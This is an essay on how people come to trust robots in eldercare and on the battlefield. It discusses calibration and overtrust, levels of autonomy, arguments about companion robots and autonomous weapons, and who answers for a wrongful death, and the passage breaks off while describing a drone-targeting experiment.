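# Trusting Robots in Eldercare and on the Battlefield

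## What trusting a robot means and what robots decide in care and war

Engineers, psychologists and philosophers who study trust in robots examine how people come to depend on machines that sense their surroundings and act in them, and when they are right to do so. These questions matter greatly in eldercare and war. Care robots remind old people to take their medicine, watch for falls, help to lift them and keep them company by talking to them. Military robots carry supplies, deal with bombs and look for targets, and some weapons may now choose what they hit.

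A night nurse with thirty residents and a drone operator with a jammed radio are in a similar position, even though a care home exists to protect people and an army to defeat an enemy. Each has to leave part of a job to a machine, cannot see how the machine reaches its results, and knows that somebody may get hurt if it fails. Depending on the machine too much or too little does damage. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition of trust many later writers on robots use, begins with examples of both. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed an Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost part of the benefit.

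### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when that person is uncertain and could come to harm. The question of trust arises only when a person depends on the agent. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a machine's output or leaving a task to it. A driver trusts her satnav if she believes it will get her to the hospital on time, and she relies on it when she follows its directions.

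Other writers run the two together. *Overtrusting robots*, a paper on how to reduce excessive trust in automation, lists a definition in which trust simply is a kind of reliance, on others not to damage one's well-being. Lee and See keep them apart with a chain borrowed from social psychology: beliefs feed an attitude, the attitude feeds an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time or self-confidence can break the chain. An operator may trust a machine and still not have the seconds needed to switch it on. The reverse happens too. Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013), in *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams*, point out that a soldier might always send the robot to the bomb, however good he thinks he is at defusing bombs himself. The risk settles the matter. So a record of how often people use a robot does not measure how far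 they trust it. (Philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust a machine in the full sense in which one trusts a friend; this definition does not depend on the outcome.)

Calibration is the match between how far people trust a machine and how reliable it is. The driver's trust is well calibrated if she follows the satnav without checking it on the motorway but checks its directions on farm tracks, where the map is old. If she follows it down a track into a river, she overtrusts it, meaning she trusts it more than its reliability warrants. If she ignores traffic warnings that have been right for months and sits in a jam, she undertrusts it. Automation bias is one common way that overtrust leads to accidents. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss what the machine missed.

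Trust can be well calibrated by luck, though, since somebody who trusts every gadget will be right about the good ones. Warranted trust is trust backed by good evidence that the machine does this task well enough in these conditions. The driver's trust is warranted on her way to work, because a year of daily trips has shown her what the satnav can do there. (Researchers also use the terms "appropriate" and "justified" trust; a systematic review by Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) lists all these terms among its keywords.) Warranted trust therefore depends on the machine as well as the person. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, call the machine's part trustworthiness, meaning how far the robot's body, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance in a given context.

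People can easily overlook the task and the conditions when they decide whether to trust a robot. Lee and See call trust specific when it distinguishes one function of a machine from another, and one moment from the next. A family that has seen a robot give two hundred medicine reminders without a mistake may conclude that it will also notice a fall. But detecting a fall uses different sensors and software, so the reminders are no evidence that it will. Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of evidence: performance (what the machine has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A daughter who knows only that the alarm has worked four times has less evidence for deciding when to trust it than one who also knows that the sensor does not cover the bathroom.

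More trust is therefore not always better, and Ososky and colleagues argue that designers of robots for soldiers should aim for calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible. They cite a review which found that ground robots in the field worked only 6 to 20 hours between failures. Such robots can still be useful if their team can foresee the failures and work around them. But trust does not automatically follow reliability. In an experiment they describe, people who worked with a diagnostic aid whose accuracy dropped from 100% to 80% afterwards rated it as less reliable than did people whose aid had been 80% accurate from the start, even though the aids were by then equally accurate.

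### From remote control to full autonomy

The more of a task people hand over to a robot, the more they have to trust it. For example, an 84-year-old woman might need a heart tablet at eight every morning. Under remote control, a nurse in another building drives the robot to her chair, speaks through its loudspeaker and watches through its camera until she swallows the tablet. With a little more automation, software detects that the pill box hasn't been opened and suggests a call, and the nurse decides whether to make it. A semi-autonomous robot does part of the task unaided while a person approves, supervises or can step in. It goes to her at eight, reminds her and, if she refuses, messages the nurse and waits. Under looser supervision, it repeats the reminder and then calls her daughter unless the nurse cancels the call. Under full autonomy, nobody oversees the robot. Its program decides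 whether to wake her, how often to repeat the reminder, whether a refusal is a whim or a symptom, and whether to send for an ambulance.

Strikes on vehicles can be divided into the same stages. At the first, an operator flies a drone by video link, recognises an armoured car and steers the drone into it. At the second, software marks a shape on the screen as a probable armoured car and recommends an attack, which the operator orders or refuses. At the third, the operator picks the car and gives the order, and the drone guides itself from there. Outlook India (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry describes its new interceptor drones this way. At the fourth, the weapon picks the car and attacks unless the operator stops it in time. At the last, people send the weapon to an area, its sensors register heat, shape, movement or speed, software compares the readings with a stored target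 profile, and the weapon strikes what matches.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. A drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 may have come close to meeting this definition. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Outlook India, human operators directed the Russian drone to the station, and its onboard software chose the exact target, probably some propane tanks. This account is based on recovered wreckage and information from Ukrainian officials and specialists. Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

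Decision-support systems are software that recommends, for example, a target and leaves the decision to a person. They rank just above remote control on the scale from remote control to full autonomy, but in practice their place depends on what the person does with the recommendation. An officer with twenty seconds and no other source of information will approve nearly everything, so the software in effect chooses the target. Israel's army says that its analysts identify targets with the help of data-processing tools, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. This account covers who makes each decision but not how much each person checks, which is what automation bias affects.

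A machine can be autonomous in one function and not in another. A drone may use its own cameras to navigate through jamming but still wait for a person's approval to fire. Simple devices can be autonomous too, since a kitchen timer gives its reminder without human help. Military writers often sort systems by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but Outlook India notes that not all states have accepted these as legal categories. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, which allows the degree of human involvement to vary between systems. In September 2026, states agreed on basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, but not on a treaty.

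### The user, the person at risk and the organisation

A robot concerns the person who uses it, the person whose welfare is at stake (who may not be the user), and the organisation that bought and deployed it. Talking only about "the user's trust" obscures how many people are involved.

In eldercare, the person who uses the robot is often also the person at risk. The woman with the heart tablet hears the reminder, acts on it and suffers if it is wrong. Nobody has a better reason to notice mistakes, but she may have dementia. If she needs the robot because she may not remember whether she has taken the tablet, she cannot keep count of how often the robot has been wrong either. Her trust can therefore be strong and sincere without being evidence of whether the robot is reliable. Someone else, such as a daughter, a nurse or the care home, has to keep a record of how well it works.

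In war these are different people. The operator uses the weapon, and nearby soldiers also depend on it to stop the enemy and to avoid friendly fire, an attack that hits one's own or allied forces. The person killed by a mistake is often a civilian who never saw the weapon or chose to trust it. Lee and See's definition of trust does not fit him because, although he is vulnerable, no one sent the weapon to help him reach his goals. An operator's trust may therefore accurately reflect how well the weapon destroys vehicles, but not the risk to people walking past them. Pagliarani and colleagues, writing about robots in homes and workplaces, consider bystanders as well as direct users when they judge whether a robot is trustworthy. Applying that standard to a weapon requires records of both how often it hits what it should and how often it hits what it should not.

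The organisation sets the alarm threshold, decides how many staff stay on duty, and may or may not keep a log of failures. Often a user can judge the organisation only by its reputation. Lee and See observe that the training and regulation behind engineering lead people to trust engineers they have never met. Ososky and colleagues distinguish trust in a robot's ability from trust in its intention, meaning the belief that it will not deceive and will act for the team's benefit. With a fall detector, the intentions that matter are those of the people who installed it. A resident may well believe that the camera detects falls perfectly but still suspect that the home bought it to cut the night shift.

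### Welfare decisions and what a wrong one costs

A welfare decision is a choice by a robot that can harm or benefit a person. "Choice" here means that a program, rather than a person, selects one action among several; it doesn't imply that the robot has a mind. The table lists welfare decisions that robots make or may soon make in eldercare and on the battlefield, along with the harm that follows from an error in either direction.

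| Setting | Decision | Cost of wrongly holding back | Cost of wrongly acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Call for help after a possible fall | A missed fall: the resident lies hurt on the floor | A false alarm: staff lose time and take the next alarm less seriously |
| Care | Repeat a medicine reminder | A missed dose | A double dose |
| Care | Halt a lift when the person moves or cries out | An injury | A frightened person left half-lifted |
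| Care | Report confusion or low mood to staff | An illness goes unnoticed | A loss of privacy, and needless tests |
| War | Fire on a vehicle | A missed threat: soldiers or townspeople die | A civilian killed, or friendly fire |
| War | Break off an attack when someone enters the area | A bystander killed | A real threat escapes |
| War | Shoot at an incoming aircraft | The aircraft reaches its target | A friendly or civilian aircraft shot down |

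The two kinds of error tend to affect different people. In eldercare, a false alarm burdens staff, while a missed fall harms the resident. A weapon that wrongly holds fire endangers its own side, but the people killed when it wrongly fires may be strangers.

For a given sensor, reducing one kind of error increases the other. The sensor yields a probability, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the robot acts. Let p be the probability that the fall (or the threat) is real, M the harm of missing a real one, and F the harm of acting on a false one. Acting does less expected harm than holding back when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a missed fall is fifty times as bad as a wasted visit, the robot should call for help whenever p exceeds 1/51, about 2%. If killing a civilian is fifty times as bad as letting a hostile vehicle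 through, the weapon should hold fire unless p exceeds 50/51, about 98%. The fifty is only an illustration. A sensor can't measure the real figure, so the organisation using the robot chooses it, even if only by keeping the factory setting, and the civilian has no say in that choice.

A low threshold also causes problems by producing more false alarms. In a hypothetical home, 40 residents each fall twice a year, and a detector catches 95% of falls but gives one false alarm per resident per week. Staff would hear 76 true alarms and 2,080 false ones a year, so about one alarm in 28 would mean a fall. A nurse who begins to walk rather than run to alarms has calibrated her trust in them quite well, but a resident who really has fallen will lie on the floor longer because of it.

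### What raises or lowers trust

Experimenters have tried to find out what affects people's trust in a robot. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled results available up to 2010 and sorted the influences into three groups: the robot, the person and the surroundings, which include the team and the task. It divided the robot group into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as appearance, personality and closeness. Ten studies reported correlations (r, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), and eleven reported differences between experimental groups (d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations). By the usual rule of thumb, an r of 0.25 or a d of 0.5 is medium-sized.

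| Influence on trust | Correlation (r) | Experiments (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All factors together | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Robot | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Robot: performance | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Robot: attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Surroundings | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Person | 0.09 | −0.02 |

The robot's performance has the largest effect on trust, which is encouraging because trust ought to follow performance. The 0.47 for attributes is less encouraging, because a friendly face can apparently raise trust by nearly half a standard deviation without making the robot any better at detecting falls.

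Most of these numbers rest on little evidence. The experimental figures for performance and for the person each come from two studies. The two on the person found +0.01 and −0.88, so an average near zero is almost meaningless. The paper's text and table differ on whether the margin of error for the correlation with surroundings includes zero. Hancock and colleagues warn against concluding that the person does not matter. Other evidence suggests that the person does matter, in ways that are hard to guess, and that a trusting temperament is not the same as overtrust. Lee and See report a study in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for the low scorers.

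*Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), also by Hancock's group, confirmed the three groups of factors and added more. Its abstract gives no effect sizes, but *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), a paper on how older adults judge assistive robots, summarises the results in words. The robot's performance and attributes still had a strong influence on trust compared with factors relating to the person. But people's personality, culture, expertise and comfort with robots now had a significant influence too, as did their expectations of the robot's performance and their satisfaction with the interaction.

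More recently, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) pooled 21 studies from 2011 to 2020 in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. After removing four extreme results, they found that the features experimenters varied, from a robot's voice to its record of fairness, raised trust by an average of 0.33 standard deviations. When they grouped the studies by what participants stood to lose, the effect was largest (0.49) where people had to rely on a robot without knowing how competent it was, and smallest (0.13) where they worked close to a large, heavy one. McKenna and colleagues take this as a reason to concentrate on performance. But their test found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.53), and only three studies involved heavy robots, the kind that might one day lift a patient.

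Earlier research also leaves open whether the same influences on trust matter equally in a care home and an army unit. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak et al., 2017) reviewed earlier work on automation and found that individual studies had not compared trust across domains. The 2011 figures also describe only attitudes. Hancock and colleagues found that researchers had measured trust almost entirely by asking people about it once, after a single encounter with the robot.

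## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

By Lee and See's definition, an old woman trusts her pill dispenser if she believes that it will help her take the right tablet. Many philosophers think this definition leaves out the most important part of trust. The woman may feel betrayed if her daughter promises to call at eight and forgets, but it would be odd for her to feel that way about a jammed dispenser, though she may be annoyed or frightened. Viehoff (2023) observes that the most prominent philosophical accounts take trust between people as their model. On these accounts, trusting someone means relying on them and also having a further attitude towards them, such as a belief in their goodwill or a moral expectation that they will keep their word. This richer attitude can be called "personal trust".

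If nobody can have personal trust in a machine, then perhaps armies should not send robots to win over a village, and care homes should not buy them to keep residents company.

### Trust in robots and in the people behind them

The case against personal trust in robots is short:

1. Personal trust makes sense only towards someone who can understand that others are counting on them and who is free to let them down.
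2. A robot does not understand this and is not free in that way.
3. So nobody can properly have personal trust in a robot. People can only expect it to work, and trust those who built it and those who use it.

In 2012, the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh examined this line of thought. He points out that somebody who agrees to watch a stranger's bag owes her an explanation if he walks off. But a man who relies on his neighbour's radio to wake him every morning can't complain if the neighbour sleeps in, because the neighbour never knew he was relying on it. A robot seems to be in the neighbour's position. Coeckelbergh thinks that when people say they trust a cleaning robot, they mean they expect it to clean, which he calls "trust as reliance". (Lee and See would already count this as trust, because it includes an expectation.) People also trust the robot's designers to have done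 a good job and its users to have decent aims, so someone who opposes a war may object to a military robot even if it is perfectly reliable.

Coeckelbergh thinks this argument depends on a mistaken picture of how trust begins, in which separate individuals assess each other and then decide whether to trust. In his view, trust mostly grows out of existing relationships, without a decision and sometimes against good reasons. People could form such relationships with robots. A robot that seems to speak and act freely might attract what he calls "virtual trust", and a plainer one might become so much a part of the household that nobody asks whether to trust it. He expects this to vary between cultures, but offers that as a hypothesis for others to test.

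This is plausible as a description of what people do. Experimenters have found people being polite to computers while denying that the computers had any human traits. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary confided in ELIZA, the early chatbot he wrote, although it did little more than repeat her own phrases back to her. But how an attitude arises does not settle whether it is warranted. After a year with a companion robot, a resident may trust it as she trusts her cat, even though the robot may have no way of detecting a stroke.

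People treat social robots as trustworthy, although the robots seem to lack the properties that would make them either trustworthy or untrustworthy. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* calls this "trust without trustworthiness" and concludes that people should not trust social robots, at least for now, because of the harm that could follow and the difficulty of saying who should put it right. Coeckelbergh is less severe, but he accepts that people may trust some robots too much. He recommends adjusting a robot's appearance until people expect the right things of it, so a robot that cannot understand speech probably should not have ears.

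### Robots in a war for civilians' support

In a counter-insurgency war, an army fights opponents who hide among civilians, and it needs those civilians on its side. Thomas Simpson, a philosopher, argued in 2011 that an army made up mainly of autonomous robots could not win such a war:

1. To win, the army needs the trust of the civilians.
2. The most important kind of trust is the expectation that others will act well because they have good character.
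3. Robots have no character. They follow rules, and will sometimes do perverse things that a person of ordinary judgement would avoid.
4. So civilians cannot rationally trust an army of robots, and it will not win.

Simpson thinks better robots would not help, because a robot with a real character would deserve the same concern as a human soldier. Sending it to be destroyed in a soldier's place would then no longer be morally better than sending the soldier.

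In a 2019 reply, the philosopher C. Lord grants for the sake of argument that civilians' trust wins wars, but attacks the idea that trust usually rests on character. Villagers seldom have any evidence of a soldier's character. Soldiers act under orders and face punishment if they disobey, so a decent soldier at a checkpoint looks much the same as one who fears a court martial. Foreign soldiers may also be decent by standards that the villagers do not share. And a villager does not always want a soldier of good character. If she wants the patrol to shoot insurgents on sight, a conscientious soldier who tries to capture them will disappoint her.

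Lord suggests that people more often trust others to perform a role. A driver trusts her regular mechanic to mend her car because he is competent and owes it to her as a customer. She doesn't need to know whether he is kind to his mother. Civilians might trust robots to guard a road on similarly limited grounds.

But the mechanic knows that his customer is counting on him. Lord accepts that people don't interact with present-day robots in this way, and that trust in them may therefore be little more than a prediction. A prediction may be enough for a villager deciding whether to drive through a checkpoint. She mainly needs to know that the robots won't fire on her car, and thousands of cars passing safely would be good evidence of that. It isn't obvious that she would learn more from glimpsing a nineteen-year-old conscript.

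No army has such a record to show her, though, and Lord's argument does not supply one. Lord even allows that civilians might reasonably trust robots because they had seen no accidents, although the real danger was high. Their trust would be reasonable given their evidence but badly calibrated, and only the army could find that out.

Simpson also argues that a villager would be unwise to depend on a government that sends only robots. If she informs on insurgents, she may face reprisals if the foreign army leaves, so she needs to believe that it will stay. A government that risks its own soldiers shows that it takes the war seriously, and the losses make it harder to withdraw. Robots are expendable, so a government that sends nothing else can leave when it likes. Simpson welcomes this result, because leaders have more reason to keep war as a last resort if winning requires risking lives.

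Lord replies that the same facts could reassure the villager. Deaths among soldiers turn voters at home against a war, and an army of robots could stay for years without such deaths. If the robots protected villagers better than soldiers could, keeping the robots at home might look like indifference. Lord is right that weak commitment is only one possible reading of the decision to send robots. Surveys could show which reading villagers would adopt, but neither philosopher has one. In a discussion whose transcript the US Department of Defense published, Robert Sparrow, a philosopher best known for opposing autonomous weapons, also said that the implications of AI for winning hearts and minds are not straightforward.

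### Trusting a rifle and trusting a comrade

Soldiers themselves have to trust the machines they fight beside. A soldier trusts her rifle because she knows what it will do when she pulls the trigger. She cannot predict the soldier next to her so exactly, but she knows what he cares about and how he thinks, which tells her roughly what he will do when the plan falls apart. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that autonomous weapons fit neither case:

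1. Soldiers can trust something because they can predict what it will do, or because they understand its values, beliefs and dispositions.
2. A truly autonomous weapon adapts to the changing conditions of war, so soldiers cannot predict it well enough.
3. The way armies buy weapons, train with them and deploy them gives soldiers no chance to understand its values, beliefs and dispositions.
4. So at present soldiers have no way of coming to trust an autonomous weapon.

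*How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, a set of slides by Roff and Danks, calls trust from predictability "thin" and trust from understanding "thick". It concludes, paradoxically, that more autonomy means less trust, at least for weapons of the near future. A missile sent to fixed coordinates goes where someone sent it, while a drone that plans its own way to a rocket launcher may take a route that nobody considered, perhaps over a school. Armies want autonomy so that a weapon can do something new when conditions change, but that ability makes past tests a poorer guide to its future behavior. Understanding the weapon is also hard, because words such as "belief" and "desire" may not apply to it, particularly if it learns.

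How predictable a weapon must be depends on where it is used. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* addresses the common worry that unpredictable weapons will hit protected people. It argues that unreliability affects how, when and where an army may use such a weapon, but doesn't justify a conclusion about the whole class. This seems right. A naval commander who knows that there are no civilian ships within forty kilometres doesn't need to predict a drone's exact path. In a town she would need to predict it exactly, or nearly so, and Roff and Danks's argument still holds there.

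Armies could also address this lack of understanding. Roff and Danks propose training a specialist handler for the weapon, much as armies do for dogs. They also propose putting the weapon through boot camp or low-stakes missions with the whole unit, and changing how armies develop and buy weapons so that everyone involved understands them. They suspect that armies may need all three measures.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, develops the handler idea in detail and calls it "humans-as-handlers". Wood argues that trust cannot require transparency, because soldiers trust one another without being able to see how anyone's brain reaches a decision. Trust in animals depends largely on familiarity. A dog's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why dogs behave as they do. Trust also depends on the animal's training. A hunting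 retriever told to fetch bolts straight for the object, while a guide dog looks after its owner first. Wood concludes that people should deal with opaque military AI as a handler deals with a dog.

The handler would join the system while engineers are still training it, see what data they use, and try hard to trick it. In the field, the handler would judge whether conditions were safe enough to let the system act and would answer for the result. Afterwards, the handler would help work out what had gone wrong and have a say in any retraining. The US Defense Department requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the AI they use, without specifying how they should get it, and this involvement would be one way. Wood doubts that software that explains its own outputs could replace this familiarity, because a soldier must first trust the explanations, and they may create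 a false sense of security.

Wood is open about where the comparison with dogs breaks down. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while software fails because of programming errors, jamming, or training data that an enemy has poisoned. One frightened dog is a local problem, but a fault in a network can spread to many weapons at once. A dog can also be sincere, and it is unclear how a machine could be. (Wood worries too that handlers may grow too fond of machines that armies mean to lose.)

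A dog that is about to bite usually growls or stiffens, and people have had a long time to learn the signs, but a program that is about to mistake a tractor for a tank may give no sign at all. A software update could also make months of a handler's experience out of date, a problem that dog handlers do not have. Wood presents the proposal as a sketch, without trials that compare handlers' gut feelings with what the systems then did. Until somebody runs such trials, a handler's confidence could be either well-founded familiarity or automation bias. Wood also wants handlers to view the system as a partner whether or not it is one, which is a little strange. This might make them more careful, but it could also lead them to expect loyalty or common sense that the system lacks.

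### Deception, lost contact and dignity in care

A companion robot raises the question of personal trust more sharply than a weapon does, because it may win an old person's affection by appearing to return it. Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that it is unethical to substitute a robot for real social interaction. Their objection can be put like this:

1. A companion robot comforts a lonely person by seeming to care about her.
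2. It does not care about her, so her comfort depends on a false belief.
3. People have an interest in really having company, beyond feeling that they have it.
4. So it is wrong to give her a robot in place of company.

In a 2012 survey of the ethics of robot care for old people, Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey share the worry about deception. They also worry about infantilisation, since carers who give an adult a robot toy may come to treat her as a child.

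One reply draws on Coeckelbergh's account of trust. People often keep up appearances with one another, and he thinks this supports trust more than it undermines it. A nurse who smiles at a resident at four in the morning may not feel like smiling. But the nurse can respond if the resident says her chest hurts, and a robot perhaps cannot. A better reply is that comfort need not depend on a false belief. People enjoy novels without thinking that the characters exist, and a resident may enjoy a robot cat in the same way.

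Sweeney (2022) argues in *Trusting Social Robots* that a robot's façade both makes trust easier and threatens to undermine it. Trust in a social robot, unlike trust in a person, must therefore rest on an independent judgement of how reliable the product is. A resident who thinks clearly can enjoy the pretence and still judge whether the robot works. A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to separate the two, and the deception argument is strongest in her case. If she tells a robot cat about her chest pain and believes that somebody has heard, she could die because nobody knows she needs help, so someone has to make sure that a person is listening too.

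The Sparrows' argument about human contact applies even if robots deceive no one. They say that almost every task in caring for old people also involves social and emotional needs. Someone who comes to wash a resident also asks about her grandson. Care providers are short of money, so they would probably employ fewer people if robots could do some of the work well. Residents would then see less of other people and be worse off for it.

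The Sparrows' fear that robots will reduce human contact is a prediction about budgets, and the opposite could happen. Suppose a robot saves a care worker an hour of fetching and carrying on each shift. The home may let her spend that hour with residents, or it may cut an hour of staff time. The Sharkeys share the Sparrows' fear but conclude that, with foresight and careful guidelines, robots could make old people less dependent and give them more chances to meet others. A robot that helps a man down to the dining room does both. Whether the Sparrows are right about a particular home depends on its staffing after the robot arrives, which a family can ask about.

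The Sharkeys also worry about dignity and control. They fear that people whom machines lift and move will feel like objects, and that they may lose privacy and liberty. An adult is entitled to run her own life, and a robot that blocks her way to the stove overrides her decision, so it may wrong her even if it keeps her safe. But dependence on human carers has its own indignities. A woman who waits forty minutes for someone to take her to the toilet has little control. A robot that steadied her on the way could give her back some independence, and some privacy too, since no stranger would have to stand by. But the robot might also carry a camera, so much depends on whether she can refuse its help or switch it off, and on who sees the pictures.

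*Trusting the (un)trustworthy?* (Llorca Albareda, Liedo and Martínez-López, 2025) examines which parts of care a robot can take on. It distinguishes rational, motivational, and personal or intimate levels of trust. The authors argue that robots can be trustworthy at the rational level and at a thin version of the motivational one. But they also argue that nobody can have an intimate relationship with a robot, and that some care, especially of highly dependent people, requires one. *Can robots be trustworthy?* (2023) is more sceptical, and asks whether "trustworthiness" is a misguided concept for social robots, because the responsiveness that designers build into them can meet only limited ethical demands.

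Llorca Albareda and colleagues think critics are wrong to look for every kind of trust in the device. They propose "sociotechnical trust", which is trust in a team of people and robots. In such a team, a nurse could offer intimacy and a machine could give punctual reminders. RUSI, a British defence think tank, takes a similar position on armies. It accepts that people can trust AI without attributing intentions or morals to it, but says this trust also depends on military organisation, command, culture and leadership.

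The proposal fits what families already do. A son who accepts a fall detector for his mother is trusting the home to respond when it goes off. The proposal also makes the standard harder to meet. Suppose a reminder robot correctly reports 98% of refused heart tablets, and on busy nights a nurse reads 80% of the reports in time. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the robot and nurse together catch about 78% of refusals on those nights (0.98 × 0.80). A family that hears only the robot's figure will overtrust the arrangement. Even a perfect robot would raise the catch rate only to 80%.

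### Who answers for a wrongful death

When a person betrays someone's trust, the victim or her family can demand an explanation. Robert Sparrow's "Killer Robots" (2007) raises the possibility that nobody would be able to give one for a death that an autonomous weapon caused. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, call this the most important argument against such weapons. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow's argument, as Simpson and Müller present it, goes as follows:

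1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the unjust killings it is likely to commit.
2. The designers cannot, because they built the machine to learn and to act in ways that they could not foresee.
3. The commander cannot, for much the same reason. An officer is not responsible when a subordinate disobeys a lawful order.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish something that does not suffer. If it could suffer, it would probably matter morally as much as a soldier, and sending it to war would be no moral saving.
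5. So armies may not use autonomous weapons.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are capable enough to act on their own but not capable enough to take the blame. Simpson and Müller use the same comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and the adults who helped him are plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Someone who lets a learner drive alone is negligent, even if the learner can nearly drive. In the same way, they say, commanders and politicians who release a nearly competent machine are responsible for what it does. This is convincing where the people in charge could see that unjust killings were likely. But it would be harsh to blame a junior operator whose superiors had assured him that the weapon was safe, and Wood's plan to hold handlers responsible would need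 to protect such operators.

Simpson and Müller concede that some deaths would still be nobody's fault, but they think that this is true of engineering in general. Suppose that a bridge is safe for vehicles of up to five tons. If it falls under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is to blame. If there was too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because making every bridge strong enough for such floods would waste money that could do more good elsewhere. They call the reliability that a system ought to have its "tolerance level". Public authorities would set one for autonomous weapons, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapons only in the conditions it covered. Each would be to blame for deaths that resulted from their own failure. (Someone may owe compensation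 without being to blame, which is a matter for the law.)

Investigators may not be able to tell from a single death whether a weapon meets the standard. Simpson and Müller compare the weapon to a malaria drug that should cause hallucinations in at most one patient in a thousand. Checking whether the drug stays within that limit requires a count across many patients, not one case. Likewise, if the tolerance level allowed a weapon to attack one civilian for every hundred combatants, investigators would need records of many attacks to know whether it had stayed within that level.

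Allowing any number of civilian deaths may seem monstrous, because the civilians have not agreed to the risk and the army that sends the robots takes its own soldiers out of danger. Simpson and Müller therefore ask when it is fair to redistribute risk. They adapt an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so about 40 would be expected to die. The table compares four ways of intervening.

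| Intervention | New risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for all | 20 |
| Protect most people at the expense of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half and halve it for the rest | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |
| Cut everyone's risk to a quarter | 1 in 2 million for all | 10 |

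Protecting most people at the expense of a few saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but the few, a million people, become five times as likely to die and could reasonably object. Removing the risk for half the people and halving it for the rest is also unequal, but everyone benefits. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could distribute risk this way, taking the sending army's soldiers out of danger and making the other country's civilians safer than before. Cutting everyone's risk to a quarter would be fairer still, but they assume this isn't an option, because robots can replace soldiers but not the civilians around them.

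Under their test, an army may use robots only if a civilian's risk of unjust death is lower than it would be with an all-human army, and as low as the technology allows. They compare this to building a dam above a valley that floods. The dam creates a new danger for the villagers, because it could burst, but they are better off if they are less likely to drown than before.

The test is sensible but much harder to pass than it looks. Simpson and Müller admit that nobody knows whether r₂ is lower, and they cite experts who disagree. They are most hopeful about combat in the air, under water and in sparsely populated areas, and about weapons that recognise armoured vehicles by their heat and shape. However, they expect enemies to adapt by using camouflage and human shields.

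The comparison also assumes that the same war would happen with or without robots. The test leaves out the acknowledged objection that such weapons may make governments too ready to fight. If robots halved a civilian's risk in each war but led to three times as many wars, her total risk would rise by half.

Sparrow suggests another objection, that even killing in war must show respect for the victim as a person, which a machine cannot do. Simpson and Müller answer that conventions change. Soldiers came to accept artillery, and shoppers got used to self-checkout tills, so people may one day see no special insult in a robot's attack. The tills are a poor comparison because shoppers accepted them for their convenience, whereas villagers would get used to killer robots by living through their attacks. Artillery is a better comparison, and it does suggest that distance and machinery alone do not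 make a killing disrespectful, but a human gunner still chose where to aim.

The same test is easier to apply in a care home. Here r₁ is a resident's risk of lying undiscovered after a fall when one nurse looks after thirty people, and r₂ is her risk with a detector. The home can measure both. The resident who bears the risk also stands to gain, and unlike the villager, she can often say whether she accepts the trade-off. A detector that met its tolerance level would still miss some falls, and some of those misses might be nobody's fault. But if the sensor does not cover the bathroom and the home has stopped checking on her there, the home is as much to blame as the driver who took seven tons over a five-ton bridge.

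## Laboratory experiments on when people follow a robot

Finding out when people do follow a robot, rather than when they should, takes an experiment. The experimenter decides how often the robot is wrong, so unlike a nurse or an officer, she knows how much trust it deserves and can compare that with how far people follow it.

### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes the two experiments that come closest to a decision to kill. Participants played the operator of a drone that visited twelve places, some occupied by violent enemies and others by civilian allies. At each place, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants answered from memory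 which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then gave its own answer, and participants answered and rated their confidence again. Finally, they either fired a missile or withdrew.

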